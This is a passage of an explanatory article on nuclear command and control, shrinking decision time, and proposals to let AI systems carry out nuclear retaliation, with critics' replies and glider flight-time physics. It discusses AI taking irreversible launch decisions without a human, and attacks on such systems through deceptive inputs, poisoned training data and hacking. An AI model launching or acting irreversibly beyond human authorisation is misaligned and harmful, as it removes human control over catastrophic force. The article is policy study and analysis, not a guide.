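# Compressed decision time and pressures toward automating nuclear retaliation

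## How a nuclear state would retaliate, and why minutes matter

Nuclear deterrence is the attempt to prevent an attack by making sure that the attacker would suffer unacceptable destruction in return. In addition to having weapons, a state must be able to detect an incoming attack, decide how to respond and get the order to its missile crews, possibly while its capital is under attack. The sensors, people, procedures and communication links used for these tasks are called nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

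For most of the missile age, a state under nuclear attack has had half an hour or less to decide on and order retaliation. Some strategists argue that newer weapons and attacks on the command system will soon leave a leader too little time to order any response, so a machine must make part of the decision. Critics reply that the deadline is exaggerated or self-imposed, and that giving a machine the power to launch would raise the risk of war by mistake.

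A nuclear command system has to provide more than speed. *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) describes an "always/never" requirement that the weapons always fire when the president orders it and never fire by accident or without that order. A measure that makes launch faster or more certain helps meet the "always" requirement but tends to make the "never" requirement harder to meet.

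### From detection to launch

The American procedure has the fullest public record. *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025) describes it from the first sensor reading to the turning of the keys.

The process starts with satellites, whose infrared sensors detect the heat of large rocket engines almost as soon as a missile leaves the ground. Ground stations process the data and send it to the North American Aerospace Defense Command (NORAD) in Colorado, the National Military Command Center in the Pentagon, and Strategic Command in Nebraska, which runs U.S. nuclear forces. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts later pick up the missile in mid-flight and track it well enough to estimate where it will land.

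Someone then has to judge what the signals mean, a process that the Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapons Employment Policy, Planning and NC3* divides into four steps. Surveillance is the collection and reporting of sensor data, and correlation combines that data with intelligence. In the warning step, staff check the displays by talking to the sensor sites. Assessment is an estimate of how likely it is that an attack is in progress, and it includes the personal judgement of NORAD's commander. Staff look for two independent sources that work on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar. This practice is called dual phenomenology, and it helps because a fault that produces a false reading in one source is unlikely to do so in the other at the same moment.

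The check exists because a warning system can raise a false alarm or miss a real attack. With the same sensors, lowering the alarm threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms.

The president alone makes the decision. Senior officers and officials join an emergency conference to describe the threat and set out the options. Many of these options are in a book of prepared strikes that a military aide keeps near the president at all times. Planners can design a small new strike during a crisis, but not one with hundreds of weapons. The president can wait until the warheads land before acting, or order a launch earlier. Knight-Boyle points out that time pressure could lead the president to order a launch based on satellite evidence, before radar evidence is available.

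To give the order, the president reads out a code that proves his identity. The Pentagon command centre turns the order into an encrypted message of about 150 characters containing the chosen plan, the launch time and the codes that unlock the weapons. Crews compare the message with sealed cards in their safes and then fire. Five crews of two officers control each squadron of 50 land-based missiles, and the keys of two crews are enough to launch them all. Nobody can recall a missile once it is launched. The Nautilus Institute's *U.S. Nuclear Command and Control for the 21st Century* adds that, after the first order, the command system must keep control of whatever forces survive.

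Aircraft can take over from the fixed command centres if an attack destroys them, and one type can launch the land-based missiles itself. The whole command system includes about 250 systems on the ground, in the air and in space, according to an estimate in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026).

Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025), in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)*, contrast the old and very large American and Russian command systems with China's simpler one. India and Pakistan place nuclear decisions under collective bodies led by their prime ministers, and keep their command hubs close to the political centre. This leaves them less infrastructure to maintain, but raises the worry that one well-placed strike could disable the system.

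### Warning time and decision time

Warning time is the interval between the first detection of an attack and the first impact. Decision time is the part of it that the leader actually gets:

*decision time = warning time − (detection and assessment + sending the order + launching)*

Faster missiles shorten the warning time but not the procedures that take up part of it. If warning time is 30 minutes and the procedures take 20, the leader has ten minutes to decide. If a new weapon takes five minutes off the flight, the leader has five, so losing one sixth of the warning time halves the decision time. These figures are round but plausible. In its brief on the president's launch authority, the Congressional Research Service reports that some analysts estimate the president would have less than ten minutes to decide, out of the roughly 30 that a missile from Russia would take to arrive.

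Leaders had more time in the 1950s, when the threat to North America was the Soviet bomber, which needed hours to arrive. To detect bombers, the United States and Canada built the Distant Early Warning Line, a chain of 57 radar stations around the Arctic Circle, and completed it in 1957. That same year, Cortino and Murphy write, the Soviet Union had an intercontinental ballistic missile that could hit the United States in under 30 minutes, and the new radars could not detect it. A radar network for missiles followed in 1961 and warning satellites in the 1970s. These gave Americans early notice of a launch, but the missile's flight time still limited how long they had to respond. Submarines halved that time, because they can fire from much nearer the coast. *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2019) puts it at about 30 minutes for a land-based missile and about 15 for one from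 a submarine.

Lowther and McGiffin call the latest stage of this history attack-time compression, by which they mean the shrinking of warning and decision time by new weapons. Several different mechanisms sit under that one name:

- A missile can take a quicker path. On a depressed trajectory, a ballistic missile flies lower and flatter than usual, which shortens the flight.
- A missile can escape detection for longer. Stealthy cruise missiles are mostly slower than sound, but they fly low and by roundabout routes, so the defender may notice them late.
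- A missile can be harder to interpret. A hypersonic glide vehicle is a warhead carrier that rides up on a rocket and then glides through the upper atmosphere at more than five times the speed of sound. It can change course on the way, so warning staff may be unable to say what it will hit.

The first two reduce warning time. The third can reduce decision time even if warning time stays the same, because assessment takes longer. Cortino and Murphy expect Russia's Avangard glider to reduce decision time greatly. One can calculate whether gliders arrive any sooner than the ballistic missiles they would replace.

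An enemy could also attempt decapitation, an attack meant to kill the leaders or cut the communication lines through which they would order retaliation. If it succeeds, extra time to decide is of little use.

### Launching before impact, or after it

The countdown constrains a leader only if the state wants to fire before the enemy's warheads arrive. Launch on warning means firing after sensors report an attack, while the attacking warheads are still in the air. American officials tend to call it "launch under attack". States want this option largely because their land-based missiles sit in silos at known locations, where an enemy strike could destroy them. Launch on warning has been part of American war planning since the late 1970s, according to the National Security Archive (2019), a research group that publishes declassified documents, and successive administrations have kept a prompt-launch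 approach despite steady criticism that it risks accidental war.

The alternative is to ride out an attack, waiting until warheads have exploded to decide how to respond. This is viable only for a state with a second-strike capability, meaning forces and command links that can still retaliate after a first strike. Submarines at sea provide most of this capability for the United States. Dumbacher, in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?*, notes that American policy permits a president to ride out an attack and that nothing requires a launch on warning. She also describes an intermediate proposal, "decide under attack", in which the president would order retaliation while the missiles are in flight but have the military carry it out at a set later time. She thinks the armed forces are unlikely to adopt it.

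What policy permits may differ from what the procedures encourage. The late Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a leading critic of these arrangements, wrote that American and Russian command systems lean towards launch on warning in practice. *Blair on Hair Trigger Alert* (Lewis, 2007) reproduces a passage in which he called much of the decision process "quasi-automatic", a matter of going to war by checklist. Blair was describing steps that people carry out, and handing those steps to a machine would go further.

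### Advice, advance authority and automation

Discussions of "AI in nuclear command" often run together arrangements that differ in who decides, and when.

Advice is the mildest of them, and much of it is already in use. Saltini and colleagues list software that combines sensor feeds and characterises a threat, tracks the readiness of the forces, lays out options for leaders, and composes the launch message once a person has decided. None of it makes the decision to launch. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, suggests that machine learning might also weed out false missile tracks, compare the heat of a suspected launch with that of known missiles, or spot a faulty sensor. She also warns against relying too heavily on such systems. People tend to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, which is usually called automation bias, and a leader with five minutes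 has little time to check.

Predelegation gives other people, usually commanders, authority in advance to launch under stated conditions. President Dwight Eisenhower did this in the late 1950s. *First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) reproduces his instructions. They covered cases such as a nuclear attack on the United States or a major assault on large American forces abroad, when there was no time or no means to reach higher authority. The permission lapsed as soon as a commander could contact the president or a successor. Eisenhower wanted only six or seven top commanders to read the document, and he tightened its wording so that nobody would assume the authority "through accident or misinformation". The instructions did not clearly distinguish nuclear from conventional attacks on forces overseas, so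 a commander in Europe might have used nuclear weapons first.

An automated retaliation system, once switched on, can launch nuclear weapons without a further human decision. People still write its rules and choose when to activate it, but it removes the person who could look at the situation at the time and refuse to launch. Designs differ in how much they automate. The simplest is a "dead man" switch, which launches when contact with the leadership stops. Lowther and McGiffin describe a system that would also assess the attack and choose a response from options the president had approved beforehand.

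A "human in the loop" rule requires a person to make the decision to use nuclear weapons. American policy includes such a rule. It allows machine advice, at least formally, and it allows predelegation, although the person deciding may then be an unelected general. It does not allow automated retaliation. Saltini and colleagues nonetheless class both predelegation and a fully automated launch system as "positive controls", which are measures to ensure that weapons can be fired on legitimate authority. They count predelegation as a procedural control and the automated system as a technical one.

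### The claim as a chain

The argument for automating retaliation has four steps. New weapons and new kinds of attack leave less warning time. Less warning time makes it more likely that no order to retaliate gets out. An enemy who sees this has less to fear, so deterrence weakens. Weaker deterrence is then a reason to let a machine launch. Any of these steps could be wrong, and different evidence bears on each.

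Whether new weapons reduce warning time is mostly a question of physics. They don't if they take as long as existing missiles to cover the same distance, or if satellites detect them at launch. Flight-time calculations and sensor capabilities can settle much of this question, and the answer may be different for Russia and the United States than for India and Pakistan.

Whether a short warning would keep a state from sending the order to retaliate depends on its launch procedures and on what would survive the attack. If submarines and airborne command posts can still act an hour after the first explosion, a state that fails to launch before the attacking missiles arrive would lose some of its own missiles but could still retaliate. The steps states have taken when they feared for their command systems are also evidence, since those states had strong reasons to look for weak points.

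Deterrence depends on what the enemy believes. According to Lowther and McGiffin, the adversary must believe that a surprise attack cannot prevent retaliation. But an attacker who sees some chance of avoiding retaliation may still be unwilling to rely on it. Nobody can test this directly, so the evidence comes from strategic argument, survey experiments on how people react to automated threats, and war games.

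The step from weaker deterrence to automation involves a comparison. It fails if the machine would bring more danger than it removes, and here the record of false alarms matters most, along with studies of how far people trust machine advice. It also fails if some other answer to a short deadline does the job at less risk. Official documents show which answers governments say they prefer. The main candidates are these, and a state can combine them:

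- It can build survivable forces and command links, so that no first strike removes its power to reply.
- It can predelegate, so that killing the leader does not silence the commanders.
- It can pre-empt, striking first when intelligence suggests that an attack is about to begin.
- It can automate, so that retaliation no longer depends on anyone reaching a decision in time.
- It can wait, and accept the damage of the first explosions in exchange for knowing that the attack is real.

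## The strategic case for automatic retaliation and the replies to it

Lowther and McGiffin made the best-known argument for automatic retaliation in August 2019 on War on the Rocks, a website for defence specialists. Lowther explained two months later, in *The Big and Urgent Task of Revitalizing Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2019), that designing courses on nuclear command for the U.S. Air Force had led them to doubt that even a modernised command system would give leaders enough time. They divide retaliation into three tasks: detecting the attack, deciding on a response, and directing the forces to carry it out.

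### The weapons behind the argument

Most of the weapons Lowther and McGiffin name are Russian. The shortest flight time they give is for the hypersonic cruise missile, which flies under power all the way to its target. They quote an engineer at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, who estimates perhaps six minutes from launch to impact. They also name Poseidon, an uncrewed, nuclear-armed underwater vehicle, and the Avangard glider, which travels at close to Mach 20 and, they write, can hide its target until the last few seconds. Stealthy cruise missiles are the more immediate worry, because Russia already has them and can launch them from a ship, submarine, aircraft or truck. One Russian firm sells a launcher that looks like a shipping container. Lowther and McGiffin fear that such missiles would knock out command posts and communication sites before a larger attack.

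O'Brien (2019), in *Whither Skynet?*, went through much the same list a month later and found little that changed the strategic balance. He argues that a glider on a long flight is slower than an ordinary intercontinental missile, so it gives leaders more warning. They might not know where each one would land, but they would probably know how many were coming. Poseidon could wreck a port, but it can't reach Strategic Command in Nebraska and would struggle to get near Washington through the Chesapeake Bay. O'Brien accepts that a cruise missile fired from a submarine off the coast is a real danger to the capital, but he replies that the United States faced the same danger in the Cold War and answered it by dispersing its leaders among fixed and mobile sites. He thinks Russia wants the new weapons mainly to get past American missile defences, as President Vladimir Putin has said.

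Fast missiles and stealthy missiles would also call for different automatic systems. If sensors immediately detect a missile that takes six minutes to arrive, a computer could respond sooner than a president could. Only a dead man's switch, triggered by the explosion or by silence from the capital, would help against a missile that the sensors never detect, because a computer that relies on their warning would have nothing to respond to. Lowther and McGiffin describe stealthy missiles as a threat that already exists, but they do not propose a dead man's switch, so that threat gives their proposal the least support.

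### Four ways out

Lowther and McGiffin offer four responses, the last of which is automated retaliation. The first is a much stronger second-strike capability, so that the United States could absorb a surprise attack and then decide what to do. They would put new land-based missiles on roads and railways instead of in the old silos. This option would require radical changes to a modernisation plan already priced at $494 billion over ten years. It would also require accepting the deaths of many Americans, perhaps including the country's leaders, before any response. They concede that such a force could persuade an enemy that a first strike was not worth the risk.

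The second is pre-emption. The United States would invest in intelligence that could reveal an attack in preparation, and the president would strike first. Lowther and McGiffin call this antithetical to American values but possibly better than the destruction of American society. In practice, preparations are hard to interpret. Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green (2019) point out in *A Stable Nuclear Future?* that a country getting ready to attack may look just like one getting ready to launch because it thinks it is about to be attacked.

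The third option is to put the adversary in the same position, by placing missiles near its borders or coasts until both sides find the danger intolerable and negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin believe that the 1987 treaty banning intermediate-range missiles came about this way. They acknowledge that the plan fails if one nuclear power, such as China, refuses to take part. They don't mention that, until a treaty is signed, the adversary has less time to decide and so has the same reason to automate that they see for the United States.

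The fourth option is a command system based on AI. It can look necessary only if the first option is inadequate, and that depends heavily on American submarines. Lowther and McGiffin hardly discuss submarines as a means of retaliation. O'Brien replies that some are always at sea, where a strike on silos, airfields or ports can't reach them. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who has since served in the Pentagon, told Field (2019), in *Strangelove redux*, that a country with a secure second strike can probably absorb some changes in missile speed because it can always retaliate.

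Lowther replies that submarines could survive an attack with nobody able to command them. The military calls its full peacetime communications network the "thick line" and the sparser one meant to survive an attack the "thin line". Lowther fears that both could fail before the president has assessed the attack, chosen an option and sent the order. This argument is better than the one about missile speed, but it supports sturdier communications at least as much as it supports automation. O'Brien suggests mobile command posts, spare infrastructure and a presidential aircraft that can refuel in the air, which would give the president extra hours in a fairly safe place. He also mentions the "letter of last resort" that Britain's prime minister writes for each missile submarine, telling its commander what to do if an attack has destroyed the government. Such a letter is a form of predelegation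 that needs no sensors or software.

### What the machine would do

Lowther and McGiffin foresee an arrangement in which the president decides in advance how to respond to each kind of attack. The AI system would then detect an attack, select the appropriate response from the approved options, and direct the forces to carry it out. Lowther later described this as a change from "detect-decide-direct" to "decide-detect-direct".

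Lowther and McGiffin say that their proposed system would differ significantly from Perimeter, the semi-automatic Soviet system of the 1980s, because it would be more than a dead man's switch and would determine the response from its own assessment of the incoming threat. Field inferred that the American system would not necessarily wait for a nuclear explosion. Perimeter's sensors looked for signs of nuclear detonations on Soviet soil, which are hard to mistake for anything else, while the American system could act on a warning that might be false.

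Deciding in advance also has a drawback, because the president would choose a response without knowing who had attacked, what had led up to the attack, or whether the other side was trying to stop. A president who picks from the book of prepared strikes during an attack has at least some of that information.

Lowther and McGiffin are less sure of the machine than their title suggests. They write that a "general" AI that learns would be very hard to build for this purpose, because such systems improve through repetition and nobody can practise nuclear war. A "narrow" one, limited to some analysis and some choices, is more realistic. They say AI is perhaps best suited to helping people detect an attack and pick a planned option, and that it would ease the shortage of time only "to a small degree". They add that AI is no panacea, that its failures are numerous, and that respected experts fear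 its designers may not be able to control it. These passages are hard to reconcile with the description of a machine that directs the response itself. If AI only advises, a president with six minutes still has to decide, which they admit remains a fundamental problem.

They conclude that their main concern is for the United States to stop ignoring the loss of time, whichever of the four options it chooses. Lowther returned to this point in October 2019, after a wave of criticism. He said that critics had turned the article into a straw man, that its title was meant to provoke, and that AI was one of four possible solutions. He also defended the use of AI, arguing that sceptics demand perfection from it while people make mistakes through stress, bias and groupthink. He said that overlapping safeguards have prevented a nuclear disaster so far, and that an AI system would need them too. He expected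 the technology to become less limited, and thought that the following decade would settle whether AI or some other means was the answer.

In March 2024 the two returned to the subject in an article that War on the Rocks lists as *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever*, so the doubts of 2019 had not made them back away from the idea. The title also keeps the name "dead hand", which Lowther had earlier said was meant to attract readers.

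### Commitment, from Schelling to Reiter

An older argument for automatic retaliation is that a leader might choose not to retaliate, even with plenty of time to decide. Once the enemy's warheads have landed, firing back saves nobody, so an attacker might hope that the survivors would hold their fire. The threat of retaliation deters only if the attacker expects it to be carried out anyway.

Thomas Schelling, an economist who shaped much of Cold War deterrence theory, worked on the related problem that a leader can't credibly promise to start a nuclear war over a limited dispute, because that would be suicidal. But the leader can take steps that raise the risk of such a war, and leave the other side to decide whether to keep living with that risk. Schelling called this the "threat that leaves something to chance". He illustrated it with a "little black box", which Johnson (2023), in *Nuclear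 Brinkmanship in AI-Enabled Warfare*, uses to think about AI. Once the box is running, war begins on any day when a certain combination comes up, and nobody can stop the box until the other side complies. In this theory, the more automatic the response is, the less the other side gains from testing the leader's nerve, so the dangerous period may also be shorter.

In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the RAND strategist Herman Kahn described an extreme form of automatic retaliation that he called a "doomsday machine." A computer connected to sensors would set off bombs powerful enough to destroy human life on Earth if, say, five nuclear weapons exploded over the United States. Kahn intended the machine as a thought experiment and rejected it as a real policy because nobody could control it and a failure would kill everyone.

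The modern version of the argument comes from the political scientist Dan Reiter. In a passage quoted in *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026), he describes giving a computer the power to carry out a commitment as perhaps the most extreme way for leaders to tie their own hands. It solves the problem, he writes, "because a computer is untroubled if an action is genocidal or suicidal." Schwartz and Horowitz compare a nuclear crisis to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head for each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window wins if the other driver sees it. Leaders can do something similar without a computer, for example by putting missiles on high alert or giving junior officers the authority to fire, but somebody must still choose to launch. A machine removes that choice at the decisive moment, unless its designers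 have included an override.

Automation may not add much to the threat of ordinary retaliation. Johnson cites research on the psychology of revenge, which helps explain why leaders would readily strike back even when they had nothing to gain. An attacker who had just destroyed American cities could hardly count on the survivors to hold back. Automation matters more for threats that a human leader would have good reason to abandon. In Schwartz and Horowitz's example, Russia invades Estonia and announces that a computer will launch a nuclear weapon if NATO intervenes. Their experiments with British legislators and citizens suggest that such a threat could have some effect. The commitment argument is therefore stronger for a state that wants to keep conquered territory than for one that only wants to ensure retaliation.

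### Why the enemy must know, and may not believe

An automatic retaliation system can deter an enemy only if the enemy knows about it. In Stanley Kubrick's 1964 film, Dr. Strangelove complains to the Soviet ambassador that a doomsday machine is useless if it is kept secret, a scene that Field recalled when reporting on the American proposal. The Soviet Union nevertheless kept Perimeter secret from the Americans. According to former Soviet officers whose accounts Horowitz and colleagues discuss, it was meant to influence Soviet leaders, who would feel less pressure to fire on an ambiguous warning if they knew that retaliation would follow even after their deaths.

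Even a state that announces an automatic retaliation system has trouble proving that it exists, because the automation is in software, which is hard to demonstrate before a war. Horowitz and colleagues illustrate the problem with Kahn's game of chicken, in which a driver tears out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. In their version the driver can't throw the wheel out, so the other driver doesn't know that the first can no longer swerve.

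Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, add that no state is likely to share the source code, since the enemy would search it for weaknesses. States also have an obvious incentive to bluff. If automated threats deter attacks, a state can gain that deterrence by falsely claiming to have a machine, without the risk of operating one, and its rivals will suspect as much. A public announcement could make the claim more believable because it puts the leader's reputation at stake, and foreign intelligence services may find evidence for or against it. An autocrat known to distrust the army would be more convincing than most leaders. If a state were caught lying, its next announcement would be less likely to be believed.

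The enemy need not be certain. Suppose that it puts the chance of retaliation by human beings at *h*, and the chance that a machine exists and is switched on at *q*. If a working machine always retaliates, then:

*expected chance of retaliation = h + q × (1 − h)*

The machine contributes only the second term. Suppose, with invented figures, that the enemy gives even odds that the machine is on. If the enemy already thinks human retaliation 95 per cent likely, the machine adds two and a half percentage points to the perceived chance of retaliation. If the enemy thinks human retaliation only 40 per cent likely, the machine adds 30 points. A secret machine adds nothing because its *q* is zero, while a successful bluff produces a positive *q* without a machine. The danger of an accidental launch depends only on whether the machine is really on, so a state that builds one and is not believed takes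 on the full danger without any added deterrence.

There is reason to think that *q* would usually be low, because leaders dislike giving up control over escalation and so avoid solutions to the commitment problem that require it. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, cites Reiter's 2025 book *Untied Hands* on this point. New Paradigms Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry* similarly argues that this is presumably the decision national leaders would be least willing to hand to a computer, though it notes the Soviet exception. A rival who agrees will doubt an announcement of automatic retaliation.

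### Which states have most reason to automate

The argument from asymmetry is based on the wide variation in *h* between countries. Horowitz and colleagues proposed in 2019 that the less a state trusts its ability to retaliate, the more attractive risky automation becomes. Automation gives a state with a secure second strike a little more speed and a new source of accidents, but a state that expects to lose its weapons or its leaders in the first hour may think the accident risk worth bearing.

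For the United States, this makes Lowther and McGiffin's proposal look like a poor trade-off. Horowitz and colleagues expect states in its position to keep their existing non-autonomous systems. Field reports that Lowther and McGiffin object to relying on a second strike because by then a first strike has already happened. That is true, but automatic retaliation doesn't stop the incoming warheads either. It could save some American missiles from destruction in their silos, or save lives by deterring the attack, but submarines at sea already provide much of that deterrence.

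Russia is a mixed case. It has a large arsenal, including mobile missiles and submarines, so few of its rivals could hope to disarm it. But O'Brien describes a persistent Russian fear that American precision weapons, combined with missile defences, might make a first strike possible. The Soviet Union had an even larger arsenal and still feared decapitation enough to build Perimeter, which suggests that fear matters here as much as the number of warheads that would survive.

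Horowitz and colleagues wrote in 2019 that Chinese officials doubted their warning systems would detect a sudden disarming strike, and worried about that more than about false alarms. American officials had the opposite priority. China was investing in AI to help its forces recognise such a strike sooner. States with smaller arsenals and fewer command hubs may have even more reason to fear one. A regime afraid of a coup might automate so that a few trusted people could control the weapons without relying on the officer corps. Schwartz and Horowitz also think that a state losing a conventional war might gamble on an automated nuclear threat.

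The pattern is plausible, but it rests on theory and one famous case. Horowitz, who wrote or co-wrote most of this work, said in 2026 that there was no empirical evidence to settle how AI would affect nuclear stability. He still expects confidence in the second strike to be the main influence on how much risk states take, and that confidence could fall. AI could help drones follow mobile missile launchers, or help sensors detect submarines as they pass through narrow waters. He doubts that this would make a disarming strike practical, because a launcher can move after a drone spots it and before a missile arrives, and small underwater drones have limited power and poor communications. Even so, governments may act on the fear of a disarming strike.

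Many of the states with the strongest motive to automate retaliation have fewer warning satellites and radars than the United States, which is part of why they are insecure. An automated system in such a country would therefore have less evidence to work from and fewer independent sources to check it against.

### What could go wrong inside the machine

Critics' most common objection is the lack of experience. Engineers train modern AI systems on large numbers of real examples, but no country has ever fired nuclear missiles at another. Horowitz told Field that an early-warning algorithm would have to rely entirely on simulated data. Older systems that follow hand-written rules have a similar problem, because the people who write the rules may not know the signs of a coming attack.

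The objection is stronger for some tasks than for others. States regularly test missiles and launch space rockets, so sensors have recorded many real launches, but they have never recorded the start of a nuclear war. A machine might therefore become good at recognising a missile but remain poor at telling whether it was part of an attack. Lowther and McGiffin's system would have to act on the second judgement.

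O'Brien is more concerned with the quality of the data the system would receive in a crisis or war. Before a war, an adversary has good reason to feed false information to the other side's sensors. During a war, it may destroy those sensors and their communication links. He argues that the game of Go is a bad guide to such conditions because both players can always see every stone. (Lowther and McGiffin had brought up Go to make a separate point, that a nuclear war allows no practice games.) O'Brien adds that a system that reacts to every lost or suspicious signal is liable to launch by mistake. If its designers make it tolerant enough to avoid this, it is hard to see how it would do better than the people it replaced.

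Hacking could cause either kind of failure. Schwartz and Horowitz describe an intruder who tries to start a war between two enemies, and another who disables a country's retaliation before attacking it. Some attacks need no break-in. Horowitz and colleagues explain that an adversary can construct inputs that a neural network misidentifies with high confidence, or can corrupt its training data. Ordinary bugs are also a danger. In 2007 a software fault caused eight American F-22 fighters to lose navigation and some communications when they crossed the international date line.

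The designer also has to choose between a rule-based system and machine learning. Engineers can read the rules in a rule-based system, but it often performs badly in situations that nobody foresaw. Machine learning handles variety better, but even its designers may be unable to explain a given result. Schwartz and Horowitz think this opacity could lead to errors that would be less likely in a rule-based system like Perimeter. The first real test of an automatic retaliation system would be an unprecedented situation, which its rules would be likely not to cover and in which engineers would most want to understand its output.

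The machine's main advantage, its speed, also leaves less time to correct any of these faults. In the "flash crash" of 2010, automated trading helped to wipe hundreds of billions of dollars from American share prices within minutes, though the market recovered. Horowitz and colleagues use the term "tight coupling" for systems in which one event triggers the next with little time for anyone to intervene. If two rival states both had automatic retaliation, they could go to war without anyone in either government deciding to. A mistaken launch by one would register on the other's sensors as a real attack, and the second system would retaliate, correctly following its rules.

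Lowther is right that human beings make mistakes too, and that safety comes from layers of checks, but some of those layers take time. The American practice of waiting for radar to confirm what satellites have seen takes several minutes, and a computer can't shorten that wait because the missile must first come within the radar's field of view. An automated system would have to either wait for the radar and lose part of its speed advantage, or give up the best safeguard in the present system. People who doubted a warning have kept false alarms from going further, and the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov is the usual example.

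O'Brien's last objection is about accountability, not reliability. He quotes a 1970s IBM training document, which said that a computer can't be held accountable and so must never make a management decision. Johnson makes a similar point from the ethics of war, which requires a proper authority to decide on the use of force. Lowther and McGiffin could reply that the president had approved every option beforehand, but approving a rule is different from judging that the present situation is the one the rule was written for.

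### Using AI without letting it launch

Many of those who reject automatic retaliation, including O'Brien, want more AI in the nuclear system. He cites the *Aleksandrovsk*, a Soviet cargo ship that American intelligence photographed in 1962, first loading at a naval base where the Soviet Union stored nuclear warheads and later unloading in Cuba. Analysts connected the photographs only in January 1963, after the missile crisis had ended. During the crisis, American commanders had been planning to bomb and invade Cuba without knowing that this evidence of nuclear warheads was in their own files. He argues that software that connected such reports quickly would have been invaluable, and it would have needed no authority to launch weapons.

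Jessica Cox and Heather Williams argue in *The Unavoidable Technology* (2021) that AI can strengthen nuclear stability. Depp and Scharre develop this position in more detail in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability* (2024). They think AI could improve early warning and make second-strike forces more resilient. They also want the United States to explicitly renounce dead hands and any standing launch order that includes an algorithm. Renouncing such orders would rule out Lowther and McGiffin's scheme, in which the president approves the responses in advance and the machine applies them. Depp and Scharre agree that hypersonic and advanced cruise missiles may call for a response, but they would respond by strengthening second-strike forces.

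This approach tackles the shortage of time directly. Horowitz notes that software that recognises a launch sooner would give the leader more minutes to think. Other applications protect the order once someone has given it. Horowitz and colleagues suggest long-endurance drones that could stand in for destroyed satellites, and networks that automatically repair themselves after jamming or physical damage. If Lowther's deepest worry is that the thin line will fail, these proposals address it without changing who decides.

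Advice can still mislead, and Depp and Scharre spend much of their article on how to prevent that. If an algorithm detects a missile being fuelled, for example, displaying "preparing to launch" instead of "fueling" adds a conclusion that may be wrong. They ask whether the military should require two independent algorithms, trained on different data, as it now looks for two kinds of sensor. They also warn against using a person as a mere backup, because someone who has watched a reliable machine for hours is unlikely to notice a rare error and take over in time. In 2003, American crews operating Patriot air-defence batteries in Iraq shot down two friendly aircraft, even though a person had the final decision in both cases.

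Johnson is more sceptical that such tools will give commanders extra time. He argues that tools that give commanders a better picture may also speed up the fighting, so that the time gained is lost again. The effect probably depends on how a tool is used. An algorithm that rejects a false missile track saves time for everyone, whereas one that helps to find targets faster leaves the other side with less time.

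In practice, the Pentagon has not rushed to use AI in nuclear operations. In June 2026, Scharre and Depp judged in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* that this use had lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work. Some nuclear projects were going ahead, including the use of AI to protect the nuclear command system from cyberattack.

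## Flight-time calculations for hypersonic and other missiles

The case for automatic retaliation relies heavily on hypersonic weapons, and strong claims about them are still common. Hays (2025), in *Strategic Implications of Hypersonic Attacks from Space*, writes that their speed and unpredictable paths compress decision timelines "to mere seconds". Readers can check much of this by calculation, because a missile's flight time depends on a few well-understood forces, and when it is detected depends mostly on heat and geometry.

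In *Modeling the Performance of Hypersonic Boost-Glide Missiles* (2021), Cameron Tracy and David Wright calculated the flight time of a hypersonic glide vehicle and compared it with that of a ballistic warhead on the same rocket. Tracy worked at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an American group that favours arms control, and Wright at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

### Boost, glide and dive

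A glider starts its flight like any other long-range missile. A rocket burns for a few minutes, then drops away and leaves the vehicle coasting above the atmosphere. A ballistic warhead would keep coasting along a high arc to its target. The glider instead drops back into the upper air, pulls up, and settles into a long, nearly level glide, held up by lift. Near the target it dives, and it can fly upside down so that lift pushes it towards the ground.

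Tracy and Wright modelled the HTV-2, an experimental American glider that flew in 2010 and 2011. Four forces act on it: gravity, lift, drag, and the apparent centrifugal force on anything that moves fast around a curved Earth. Six equations follow its speed, direction, position and altitude from moment to moment. For flight straight ahead, the two that matter most are:

*dv/dt = −D/m − g sin γ*

*dγ/dt = L/(mv) − (g/v − v/r) cos γ*

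Here *v* is speed, *γ* the angle of the path above the horizontal, *m* mass, *D* drag, *L* lift, *g* gravity and *r* the distance from the Earth's centre. In the first equation, drag always slows the glider, while gravity slows it in a climb and speeds it up in a descent. In the second, lift bends the path upwards and gravity bends it down. The term *v/r* accounts for the ground curving away beneath the glider, which reduces the lift a fast vehicle needs to stay up.

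The main inputs are a mass of 1,000 kg, a speed of about 6 km a second at the start of the glide, and a lift-to-drag ratio of 2.6. Acton (2015), in *Hypersonic Boost-Glide Weapons*, estimated that ratio from Defense Department data on the test flights. He also used a simpler trajectory model to calculate how much warning a boost-glide attack would give. Its range of 7,500 km agrees well with the 7,630 km that Tracy and Wright's model gives for the same starting conditions.

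A ratio of 2.6 means that every 2.6 units of lift cost one unit of drag. In a level glide, lift has to make up the difference between gravity and the centrifugal effect, so:

*loss of speed per second ≈ (g − v²/r) ÷ 2.6*

At 6 km a second, the glider slows by about 1.6 metres per second every second. At 3 km a second, it slows twice as fast because it needs more lift, which creates more drag. This simplified calculation implies that the glider travels about 5,800 km while slowing from 6 to 3 km a second, compared with 6,000 km in the full model. A ballistic warhead passes through thick air only briefly, at the beginning and end of its flight, and keeps most of its speed in between.

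### Flight times on the same rocket

A hypersonic glider takes a shorter path than a ballistic warhead but loses speed along it, so it isn't obvious which arrives sooner. Tracy and Wright modeled a glider and a warhead of the same mass, both launched on a Minotaur IV rocket. They calculated the warhead's flight on a depressed trajectory and on the normal path, which needs the least energy for a given range and climbs more than 1,000 km above the Earth.

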